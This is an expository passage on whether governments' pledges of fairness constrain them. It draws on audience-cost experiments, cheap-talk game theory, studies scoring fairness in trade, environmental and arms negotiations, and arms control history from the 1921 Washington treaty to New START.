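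For a commitment to reassure or deter a rival, the rival has to know that breaking it would cause the leader to lose approval at home. Takei and colleagues tested this on 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a foreign country that objected to an American military base in a neighbouring state. Some read that its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that the leader made no threat. They then guessed whether the country's own people would approve of how their leader handled the situation. Expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points when the country was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, but this difference could be due to chance. Before they learned the outcome, respondents who read about a threat were also more likely to expect an attack,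 by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

Real leaders may be less perceptive. Historians of the Cuban crisis doubt that Khrushchev paid much attention to American domestic politics, and other research suggests that experienced leaders trust their own beliefs about an adversary more than the adversary's signals. Takei and colleagues reply that historical cases understate audience costs, because a rival who takes these costs seriously may give way before a crisis begins. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with historical cases.

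The size of the cost is a bigger problem. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz's experiments showed that audience costs exist but didn't weigh them against the political costs of going to war. If a president would lose support by backing down but lose more by fighting, the threat to fight would not be credible. Similarly, voters may dislike a leader breaking a promise of restraint but like what the leader got by breaking it, especially if the loser was a rival. The audience cost could then be very small, or even negative.

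It is also unclear how far findings about threats apply to promises. Some people who disapprove of an empty threat may object to the threat itself, as reckless or incompetent, rather than to the retreat. A pledge of fairness gives them no such reason, so only the penalty for inconsistency carries over. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, argued that if voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who publicly promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it, and designed a survey experiment to test this. A promise to stay out of a conflict is much closer to a pledge of fairness than a threat is, but it is still far more definite, because anyone can see whether troops have crossed a border. Scholars have applied the idea of audience costs to many subjects besides military crises, but Bearce and Cook (2015), who study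 environmental agreements, describe the evidence on how citizens react as somewhat mixed.

### Whether a bad reputation spreads

A government loses more by breaking a promise if doing so also ends other cooperation. In the example where T is 21 and d is 0.8, a government that cheats on fish gains 18 immediately and loses 8 because cooperation over fish ends. Suppose the two countries also cooperate on trade and on policing their border, with the smaller payoffs from the table, and that cheating on fish would end all three arrangements. The loss would then be 24, so the government would keep its promise even if c were zero. It would do so even if it could cheat on all three at once, because that would gain it only 22.

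The cost of breaking a promise therefore depends heavily on whether governments judge one another on their overall record or issue by issue. George Downs and Michael Jones argued that a state has several reputations, which can differ from one treaty to the next. Governments have good reason to keep these reputations separate. A country that cuts off trade because another broke a fishing agreement hurts its own exporters, so it may prefer to limit its response to fisheries.

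The 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany suggests that a bad record in one field may count for little in another. Germany had openly abandoned the limits on its army that spring, yet Britain signed an accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of its own. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) classes the German signature as insincere and says the British worried that they could not judge Hitler's real strength but thought trusting him was a chance worth taking. Britain may simply have preferred a doubtful limit to none, but Germany still found a partner for a new arms agreement after breaking an earlier one.

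### What costless words can do

If c is close to zero, a pledge of fairness is cheap talk, the term economists use for messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. The legal scholars Posner and Goldsmith (2000), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, argue that even purely self-interested governments would use moral language. They were replying to critics of rational-choice theories, who had argued that moral language in diplomacy proves those theories wrong because leaders who cared only about power would not make moral arguments that nobody would believe. Posner and Goldsmith answer that self-interested governments would make such arguments to avoid suspicion, since they may want to hide hostile aims or political instability, and to coordinate when both sides can gain. People use the language of obligation to settle matters among themselves,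 and it works just as well between governments with no interest in morality.

Their first reason implies that a pledge is weak evidence of sincerity. If every government that wants to look harmless professes fairness, sincere and insincere governments will use the same words, and only a refusal to use them would reveal anything. This view is bleaker than Elster's, which holds that even selfish parties moderate their demands when they have to sound impartial.

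Costless statements can have more influence than the second reason first suggests. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers two tests of whether to believe a statement about the speaker's plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once others believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. When two friends who want to eat together are choosing a restaurant, "I'm going to the second one" passes both tests. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, "I will cooperate" fails both, because the speaker wants to be believed but will cheat whether or not the other player believes it.

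Many situations lie in between. Farrell and Rabin describe two hunters who each get 9 if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who catches rabbits gets 7 if the other does the same and 8 if the other goes after the stag, while a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. "I will hunt the stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to believe the promise does best by keeping it. But it isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other goes after the stag, and so has reason to make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is useless here, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it helps a good deal.

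The promise "I will keep my catch limit as long as you keep yours" belongs in the same category when d is above the threshold. Each government would keep the promise if it expected the other to, but a government that planned to overfish would make the same promise. Farrell and Rabin discuss similar talk between two firms that want to limit output, and note that competition law discourages rivals from discussing prices, which would make little sense if their words had no effect. Below the threshold, the promise is not even self-committing, so words alone should not help.

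A large enough c would make the promise more informative. Farrell and Rabin note that such an offer becomes self-signalling if punishment leaves the side that cheats sufficiently worse off than if the two sides had never cooperated. With T at 21 and d at 0.8, c would have to exceed 25, twice the level needed to make the promise worth keeping.

Baliga and Sjöström model how talk might prevent an arms race. Two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither does, but would arm if they expected the other to. A very few, the aggressors, would arm regardless, and neither government knows which kind it faces. The small risk of facing an aggressor makes the most nervous governments arm, which gives slightly less nervous ones a reason to arm, and so on. Under some conditions, this makes an arms race certain. If the governments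 can first exchange messages, with no penalty for lying, and aggressors are rare enough, the probability of an arms race can fall close to zero.

Baliga and Sjöström use three types of government to explain why friendly messages call for caution. A peaceful type sends a conciliatory message to avoid provoking the other side. A committed aggressor sends the same message because it wants its victim unarmed. The middle type, which wants to match whatever the other side does, sends a hawkish message because it would rather face a more heavily armed opponent than be unsure what the opponent will do. A hawkish message therefore identifies a government that would still cooperate if it could be sure the other side would too, while a conciliatory message could come from either a peaceful government or an aggressor.

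Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of arms talks with sincere and insincere parties. In 1912 Britain sincerely tried to limit battleship construction, but Germany took a hawkish line and the arms race continued. In 1935 Britain was sincere but Hitler was not. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they agreed to stop most nuclear tests. The benefits of talk disappear if each side prefers to arm no matter what the other does, or if striking first brings a large advantage. Retaliation is also least likely to hold an agreement together under those conditions.

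Hostile statements can change what an adversary believes about a government's intentions, even when making them carries no direct penalty, because they risk provoking the adversary. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) points out that a government that feels threatened can arm, look for new allies or attack first, as well as give in or stand firm. A pledge of fairness carries no comparable risk, so it is easier to give and reveals less about a government's intentions.

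Talk may also help governments choose among stable arrangements. The folk theorem in game theory states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst outcome the other could force on it. Many of those outcomes are lopsided. For example, the north could keep its limit every season while the south exceeds its own every third season. The north would average 2 per season and the south about 3.7, and since the north would get only 1 if cooperation collapsed, it might accept this indefinitely. The threat of retaliation can sustain this bargain just as it can sustain an equal one. If both governments had pledged to deal fairly, the north could object that the south would never accept the same arrangement with the roles reversed.

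Farrell and Rabin doubt that talk would lead to the equal bargain. They expect that when two sides both want an agreement but prefer different ones, each will argue for the one it prefers, and the argument can use up much of the agreement's value.

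## Do fairer negotiations produce better agreements?

Attention to fairness might instead help the parties reach a better agreement. Researchers have tested this by scoring how fairly past negotiations ran and comparing the scores with how well the negotiations turned out. Most of this work comes from Cecilia Albin of Uppsala University, Daniel Druckman of George Mason University and Lynn Wagner of the International Institute for Sustainable Development. In *Justice and Effectiveness in International Negotiations*, Albin and Druckman draw on more than 60 negotiations over trade, arms control and the environment. They conclude that fairness is central to reaching effective agreements, but that the kind of fairness that matters varies.

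### How researchers scored the talks

The study of 20 environmental negotiations, which Druckman and Wagner (2016) summarise in *Justice and Fairness in Negotiation*, illustrates the method. Half of the negotiations involved two to four parties, and the other half at least 20. They ended between 1911 and 2009 and dealt with subjects from fisheries to the ozone layer. The researchers had no complete list of environmental negotiations to sample at random, so they chose cases to cover a wide range of subjects, periods and regions. They chose them before writing their hypotheses or deciding how to measure success, which made it harder to favour cases that suited them.

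An expert on environmental negotiation and a graduate student then read books and articles about each case. They looked for the four standards of fair division and for four principles of fair procedure: representation, fair treatment, openness and voluntary agreement. For each principle that came up, they judged whether its influence on the talks was positive, mixed or negative, and how significant it was. Scores ran from 0 (a highly significant negative influence) to 3 (a highly significant positive one).

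The effectiveness score had five equal parts:

- how many issues the parties resolved
- how long they took
- how widely they supported the result
- how comprehensive the agreement was
- how far it produced joint gains instead of just dividing what was already there.

Coders also stated how confident they were in each score, and the researchers gave less weight to the doubtful ones.

This way of scoring may exaggerate the link between fairness and success. Coders rated a principle partly by its influence on the talks, so a principle that visibly helped the parties agree scored high. Some categories also overlap. If nearly every government signs willingly, a coder may record both voluntary agreement, which counts as fairness, and wide support, which counts as effectiveness.

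### Trade, weapons and the environment

The researchers compared the scores using correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that effectiveness rose in a perfect straight line as fairness increased, and −1 would mean that it fell in one. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two had no straight-line relationship.

Fair procedures are most consistently linked to better agreements in trade. *Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) examined 22 trade negotiations and found very strong correlations between fair procedure and effectiveness, both in two-party talks and in larger ones. The correlations for fair division were significantly weaker, and fair division made a difference only when the procedures were fair too.

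*Bargaining over Weapons*, a study of weapons talks by the same two researchers, found a narrower effect. Fair procedure was associated with effectiveness in ten bilateral negotiations but not in ten multilateral ones. About five of the ten bilateral cases accounted for most of that association. In the multilateral talks, fair division was associated with more substantial agreements.

In the environmental cases, the pattern was nearly the reverse. In the ten large negotiations, fair procedure had a correlation of 0.81 with effectiveness. It also correlated with resolving more issues (0.85) and reaching more comprehensive agreements (0.75), but less strongly with speed. In the ten small negotiations, fair procedure had no significant link with effectiveness at first. When the researchers controlled for differences in fair division, the correlation was −0.67, meaning that talks with fairer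 procedures tended to be less effective.

| Subject | Cases | Fair procedure in small or two-party talks | Fair procedure in large talks | Fair division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 22 | Strong link with effectiveness | Strong link | Matters only if procedures are fair |
| Arms control | 20 | Strong link, mostly from half the cases | No clear link | More substantial agreements in large talks |
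| Environment | 20 | No link, or a negative one after adjustment | Strong link | Moderate link; small talks finish sooner |

Fair procedure therefore does not have the same effect in all three fields. The researchers suggest that the parties in the small environmental talks were often unequal, with a polluting country on one side and its victim on the other. Rules that treated them as equals may have clashed with the balance of power. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs testing on other cases.

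Large arms talks may also be difficult because of grievances that a well-run conference would not remove. *Justice and Negotiation*, a review of the field by Druckman and Wagner (2015), notes that developing countries regard the norms against spreading nuclear weapons as unjust because those norms widen an existing inequality. In *The Justice Motive in Multilateral Negotiations*, Wisotzki (2026) finds that claims about justice in United Nations talks, including talks on the arms trade, have sometimes helped governments cooperate and sometimes hindered agreement.

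Some parts of fair procedure also matter more than others. In the large environmental talks, fair representation had the strongest link with effectiveness, at 0.79, and openness mattered less. In some arms talks, secrecy seems to have helped. *The Role of Process in Arms Control Negotiations* finds that in the talks on banning nuclear tests and the first round on limiting strategic arms, private channels that shut out most officials led to concessions when the formal sessions stalled. A government that promises a fair process may therefore have to choose between letting everyone follow the talks and getting a result.

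### Whether the agreement lasts

Even a comprehensive agreement with wide support can collapse. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin followed 16 peace agreements from the early 1990s for five years. They scored how central each of the four standards of division was to the terms, how difficult the surrounding conflict was and how well the agreement held. They counted an agreement as durable if it still served its stated goals reasonably well, even if the parties sometimes broke it.

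Agreements were less durable in more difficult conflicts, but the difference was smaller when fair division was central to their terms. Equality accounted for most of this effect. According to Druckman and Wagner's review, the peace negotiators who insisted on equality were preparing for a political system that would treat former rebels as equal citizens. A later analysis also linked fair procedure to durability, but only where equality was central to the agreement.

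Wagner and Druckman later used a broader measure of peace that included reconciliation between former enemies and reform of the army and government. Equality was again associated with better results, except in the economy, where proportionality had the stronger link. Druckman and Wagner reported in 2016 that the sample had grown to 50 cases.

These studies of governments and rebels come closer than those on trade and the environment to testing whether the parties keep their word. But equal terms may last for reasons unrelated to fairness. Two armies that have fought to a standstill are likely to accept equal terms, and neither has much to gain by fighting again. Controlling for the difficulty of the conflict removes only part of this problem, because the sides in a difficult conflict may or may not be evenly matched.

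### A dispute over a swimming pool

Historical records seldom show whether negotiators felt fairly treated. In *Procedural justice in negotiation*, Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008) had law students play the lawyers for a homeowner and a contractor in a dispute over a custom-built swimming pool, then rate how fair the process had been.

In one version of the dispute, any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Students who rated the process as fairer were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement to their imaginary clients, but their terms were no better or worse than other students' terms. Hollander-Blumoff concludes in *Just Negotiation* that fair treatment does not seem to mislead people into accepting bad deals.

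A second version let the two sides create extra value. Accounts of the result differ. Hollander-Blumoff writes that pairs with a fairer process split the extra value more evenly, but that the process had no other effect on the outcome. Druckman and Wagner report that these pairs also shared more information and achieved larger joint gains.

The students judged fairness by whether they had a chance to speak, whether they trusted the other lawyer and whether that lawyer was courteous and respectful. In a later study, Hollander-Blumoff also had observers code videos of negotiations, and courtesy and respect had the strongest influence by both measures. Fairness in this sense is a much weaker standard than fairness in reasoning, since a negotiator can listen patiently and speak politely while making a one-sided demand.

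The simulation does not prove that fair treatment made the students more willing to settle, because Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler did not assign some of them to negotiate fairly and others unfairly. They describe both studies as correlational. Students who were pleased with a deal may have remembered the talks as fairer than they were. The students also never had to carry out a deal, so the study could not measure whether they would have kept to one. Hollander-Blumoff cites a study of mediation that followed the parties for six months. How fair they had found the process was a better predictor of whether they kept the agreement than how happy they were with its terms.

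Professional negotiators may react differently, as an experiment on apologies suggests. Hollander-Blumoff describes how the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt asked people to imagine that they had been hurt in a bicycle accident. Those who received an apology wanted less money to settle. When Robbennolt gave lawyers the same facts and asked them to act for the injured person, an apology led them to aim for a larger settlement. An apology can also be legal evidence of fault, which gives lawyers a reason to ask for more. Diplomats, too, negotiate on behalf of others. Courteous treatment might win them over but have no effect on the ministers who must approve an agreement and may never have met the other delegation.

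### Eleven negotiations and two explanations

In *Procedural Justice, Problem Solving, and Negotiation Outcomes*, Wagner and Druckman (2010) looked for similar effects among real diplomats. They studied 11 negotiations involving the United States between 1938 and 1955, from trade talks with Turkey to the treaty that restored Austria's independence. They relied mainly on declassified American diplomatic records. Coders classified the negotiators' statements as bargaining or problem solving, which included sharing information and looking for new ways to frame an issue. They also judged whether each article of the final agreement produced a joint gain, split the difference or favoured one side.

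Fair procedure, problem solving and joint gains tended to occur together. The principles of fair procedure appeared 18 times in cases where problem solving predominated and ten times in those where bargaining did. This does not establish which came first, and the researchers' explanation changed. In 2010 they reported that fair procedure helped to explain why negotiations with more problem solving produced longer-lasting agreements. In their 2012 version, summarised by Druckman and Wagner, problem solving linked fair procedure to joint gains, and none of the three was related to how long an agreement lasted. However, fair division was more central in the agreements that endured.

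The 2012 account suggests that delegates who expect a fair hearing may reveal what they need, which lets the other side look for a trade that suits both. When delegates did not share this information, fair procedure did not reliably lead to joint gains. But 11 cases are too few to settle the order of events, as the change between the two versions shows.

### Small samples, hindsight and willing partners

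The other studies also have small samples. With only ten cases, even the correlation of 0.81 for large environmental talks is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.95. The correlation of −0.67 for small environmental talks is compatible with a true value from about −0.92 to almost zero. The researchers also tested many relationships. The environmental study alone had two versions of each of two fairness scores, six measures of success and three groupings of cases, which makes 72 possible correlations. Three or four of these would be expected to pass the usual threshold for significance by chance alone. The strong result for large talks is unlikely to be due to chance, but the negative result for small talks could be, since it only just passes the threshold and appears only after an adjustment.

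Hindsight could also have affected the coding. A historian who knows that a conference failed may describe its procedures more harshly than one writing about a success. Druckman and Wagner report that, to guard against this, the researchers defined fairness and effectiveness separately, coded them from different material, and varied the order in which coders scored them. The coders of the environmental cases did not know the hypotheses, but they could still have known how famous talks such as the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference had ended. Records written at the time are less vulnerable to hindsight. The study of 11 negotiations used such records, but most of them came from American officials, who may have flattered their own side.

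Governments may negotiate fairly because they already want an agreement, and this problem is the hardest to remove. The talks on early warning of nuclear accidents scored high for both fairness and effectiveness. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplied an impartial draft, and the chairs of the working groups made sure that many countries took part. But the talks took place in July and August 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster, when governments had urgent reasons to agree. Among the large negotiations, the talks on climate change and the law of the sea scored lowest on both measures. They also involved the largest conferences and very large conflicts of interest, which could have made them less fair and less effective.

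The peace agreements provide more direct evidence of this. Across the 16 cases, talks tended to be less fair when the conflict was more intense (a correlation of −0.49). Some negotiators followed fair procedures even in very difficult conflicts, but many of those agreements, including Rwanda's, did not last.

The researchers' main defence against reverse causation is that the conduct they score comes before the agreement. That makes it less likely that success caused the fairness, but a government's willingness to reach a deal could still have caused both. *Social motivation in integrative negotiation* (2003) addresses this possibility with two laboratory experiments. Its researchers gave negotiators either cooperative or selfish motives, then measured both the fairness of the process and the joint result. They examined fair procedure as a link between motive and result, which would allow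 fair conduct to help without being the original cause. In *Justice Adherence in International Negotiations*, Tritschoks writes that researchers have paid too little attention to why negotiators follow principles of justice in some cases and not in others.

### When fairness is costly

Fair procedure probably helps governments that want a deal to reach a better one, at least in trade talks and large environmental conferences. If so, a government has a selfish reason to follow it, which is good for diplomacy but makes its fair conduct weak evidence that a commitment to fairness constrains it. Under the four-part test, a commitment has to hold even when it conflicts with the government's interest. A correlation between fairness and success comes largely from talks in which fairness served that interest.

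Like a count of compliance, the effectiveness score does not measure depth of cooperation. If 30 countries agreed in six weeks to publish figures that all of them already publish, the agreement would earn high marks on most of the scale, because they resolved every issue quickly and with full support, even though no country gave anything up.

The scores also measure how delegations behaved, not whether their governments had publicly promised to be fair. A government might make such a promise and ignore it, or behave fairly without one. To learn whether the promise matters, researchers would have to compare governments that made one with similar governments that did not, in talks where each would have to give something up to be fair.

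Powerful governments can also use fair procedure to avoid making concessions. Druckman and Wagner call this "false justice" and warn that weaker parties may wrongly assume that being allowed to speak gives them a chance to gain. In the talks that produced the 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, any member of the United Nations could take part and adoption required consensus. But not every country had a seat on the smaller committees, and the industrialised countries dominated. The resulting agreement was vague and did more to divide gains than to create them. Many governments accepted it because they had no better alternative.

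## Did arms control between rivals rest on fairness or on inspection?

Promises of fairness are tested most when rivals negotiate over weapons, because a government that cheats may gain an advantage that lasts for years. Since 1921, rivals have tried both equal and unequal limits on arms, some with inspectors and some with no way to check compliance.

### A ratio for battleships

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily on new battleships. In November 1921 the American government hosted Britain, Japan, France and Italy in Washington to negotiate limits. President Warren Harding promised "simple honesty and directness" at the opening session. His secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, said the sacrifices should be "entirely fair and reasonable". Both speeches appear in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

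Hughes proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years and scrap many of those they had. The United States would give up about 846,000 tons of existing and unfinished ships, Britain 583,000 and Japan 449,000. The fleets would then stay at a ratio of 5:5:3, which would give Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage.

Hughes justified the ratio as preserving existing strength, an impartial-sounding principle that could support a Japanese fleet of about 50 or 70 percent of the American one, depending on how ships were counted. He counted unfinished ships according to how complete they were, which favoured the United States because it had 15 large ships under construction. Japan's share on that count was closer to 50 percent, so the Americans called 60 percent "very liberal" in a U.S. State Department telegram to Tokyo, *The Secretary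 of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. According to the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the Japanese delegation initially put its fleet at 70.5 percent of the American one and Britain's at 147 percent.

Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, also argued from need. He said Japan's geographical position made it "only fair" that it should have slightly more than 60 percent. Hughes replied that arguing from "general assumptions of national needs" would restart the building race. Yet Harding had told the same delegates that it was "but just to recognize varying needs and peculiar positions".

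Meanwhile, an American codebreaking office in New York was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. *The Black Chamber* (2021), published by the US National Security Agency, credits this work with helping American negotiators push Japan to its minimum position, though the agency rates the results as mixed because some translations arrived late. The office's chief, Herbert Yardley, made the stronger claim, retold by American Heritage, that the Americans knew Japan would settle for 60 percent while it was still demanding 70, and only had to wait. Hughes would hardly have accepted Japanese officials reading his cables, so the practice fails the role-reversal standard. The episode also suggests that Japan gave way because the Americans knew its limit, whatever it thought of Hughes's reasons.

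Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes minutes in which Kato asked how he could justify 60 percent to his own people and warned that it would "rankle" with them. In return, he asked for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. The final treaty stopped the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, and Japan accepted similar limits on islands including Formosa, now Taiwan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little, since he believed that Congress would never have paid for those bases in peacetime.

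The treaty provided for no inspectors. Governments notified one another when they laid down or scrapped a ship, and a battleship was hard to hide because it took years to build. The limits on capital ships held until the treaty ended in 1936. But the signatories also wanted to save money. The official text, FCDO's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" as one of the treaty's two aims. For most of the treaty's life, probably none of the three governments badly wanted to build more battleships than it allowed. If none did, the case fails the second condition of the four-part test, which requires a government's interest to conflict with its commitment.

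### Japan's case for equality

By 1934 Japan had an interest in leaving the treaty, and that December it gave notice that it would do so at the end of 1936. In a note to the Americans, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito Hiroshi wrote that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit offensive warships. A public statement, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, said that the inferior ratio damaged national prestige and would cause permanent discontent.

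Saito had also made an argument close to role reversal in remarks from that November, archived in Papers Past. People often said that 60 percent gave Japan equality of defence in its home waters. Saito said this claim assumed that the American navy might fight in the western Pacific, but never that the Japanese navy might fight in the eastern Pacific.

The United States answered in Hull's *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal fleets because their "defensive needs" differed. Thirteen years earlier, Hughes had refused to discuss national needs when Japan raised them. Japan had changed its argument too. It first asked for a somewhat larger share because of its geography, and later for the same limit for everyone. Both governments switched principles despite Elster's consistency constraint, under which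 speakers lose by doing so.

Kato's warning shows that the grievance was real long before Japan used it to justify leaving. But by 1934 Japan had also seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so it had reasons to want a larger navy whatever the ratio. The 1930 London treaty had already given Japan equality in submarines and about 70 percent in destroyers and light cruisers, but this did not satisfy the treaty's opponents in Tokyo. The unequal ratio gave them an argument that Japanese moderates found hard to answer. It is much less certain that an equal ratio would have kept Japan from leaving.

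In January 1936 the Japanese delegation walked out of talks on a new agreement, blaming the other powers' refusal to accept a common upper limit, as the United Press Association's *Naval Policy* reported. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed because they expected to win a naval race. Later that year Britain suggested keeping the freeze on Pacific bases as a separate agreement. The American officials in Pell's memorandum rejected the idea because they regarded the freeze as one concession in a larger bargain that Japan had broken, and saw no reason to keep making it.

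### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set equal terms for all parties. Each promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, and to destroy any it had. The United States had little to lose, since President Richard Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969. The convention provided for no inspections. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

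The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty documents. At about the same time, it began expanding its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the convention gave it no right to visit the site. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

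The Soviet Union made the commitment, had an interest in breaking it and broke it, so the case fails the third condition. Seventeen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Yeltsin's admission. In the fishing example, with one season a year, that delay would raise the weight a government must give the next season from 0.5 to 0.96.

Equal terms also did not convince the Soviet side that the Americans were keeping their word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, recalled that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme of their own. Inspections might have corrected that belief, although small laboratories are much harder to inspect than shipyards, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit some sites, but the arrangement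 broke down within a few years and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

### Equal numbers of unlike weapons

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in 1972. One froze the number of offensive missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

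The freeze allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, and it also gave the Soviet Union a higher limit for missiles on submarines. American negotiators could accept this because their country had more heavy bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile. Many senators looked only at the higher Soviet limits. When Congress approved the agreement, it also asked, in an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

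The ABM Treaty allowed each side two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, a belief in equality had little to do with these equal limits. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The United States offered equal limits in 1970. The next year, after defence officials became convinced that Congress would pay for four sites, American negotiators asked for four against the Soviet Union's one. They pressed for an unequal limit for most of a year, coming down to two for one, while the Soviet side insisted on equality. Nixon and Kissinger finally concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits.

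The American government would never have accepted a four-to-one Soviet advantage, so its demand failed the role-reversal standard. It dropped the demand because the other side was strong enough to refuse, which rules the case out under the fourth condition. Equal numbers also helped the two sides agree by giving them an obvious place to settle. If four to one was open to discussion, so was three to one, and neither government could have justified at home accepting the worse side of an arbitrary ratio.

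Parity was harder to apply to offensive weapons because the two forces differed in kind. In 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with multiple warheads. This satisfied Jackson's amendment and became the basis of the SALT II treaty of 1979. The equal totals left several disputes open:

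- The Soviet Union had 308 very large missiles that could each carry many warheads. SALT II let it keep them and barred the United States from building any.
- American aircraft based in Europe could reach Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States. The totals left these aircraft out.
- Britain and France had nuclear weapons aimed at the Soviet Union, and the treaty did not count them.

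Each government could reasonably claim that the equal totals left it worse off, and the principle of equality was no help in settling the dispute. SALT II never came into force. Critics in the Senate attacked the Soviet advantage in large missiles, and President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both largely kept to its limits for several years, until the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. They did so partly because each expected the other to build more if it stopped complying, and neither had urgent plans that the limits would have blocked.

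### Inspectors at the factory gates

The Soviet Union had long rejected inspections on its territory as spying, but that changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 he and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The limit was zero for both, but to reach it the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits for 13 years. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

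Equal rules led the United States to ask for less. While the Soviet Union was refusing inspections, American officials had called for the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice. In 1987 the Soviet side became willing to accept very intrusive inspections. American agencies and defence companies then had to consider Soviet inspectors walking through their own plants, and the United States scaled back its demand because it could not accept the same rule for itself. A softened demand like this can reveal a constraint, but the United States was protecting its secrets, and a government with no interest in fairness would have done the same.

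Some of the treaty's American critics thought their side had been too trusting. *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (Trachtenberg, 2026) introduces a 2025 symposium at which a panel of former officials and scholars reviewed a century of arms control. One panelist, Robert Joseph, recalled that a Soviet negotiator had asked to saw a few inches off some missile launchers and use them for farming instead of destroying them. The chief American negotiator agreed at once, without asking for the same right. Joseph said the Soviet Union later gave launchers to a nuclear-armed ally.

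The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The United States said that by the late 2000s Russia was testing a new missile that broke the ban. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing fits the view that inspection had kept the two sides in compliance. But Russia's interests had changed as well. Its officials complained that China and other neighbours, which the treaty did not bind, were building the missiles that Russia was forbidden to have. Terms that were equal between the two signatories still left Russia more restricted than China.

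### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The two countries signed it in April 2010 and it took effect in February 2011, according to TRT World's *China urges US–Russia talks after nuclear arms control treaty expires*. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry many more, so the equal totals again depended on a counting rule.

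Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and checked the number of warheads on it against what the other side had declared. The governments exchanged lists of their forces twice a year, and between exchanges they notified each other when weapons moved. They carried out more than 300 inspections before stopping in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

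Inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to admit American inspectors. It justified the refusal on grounds of fairness, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States and gave the Americans a one-sided advantage. The United States denied that anything prevented Russian inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data.

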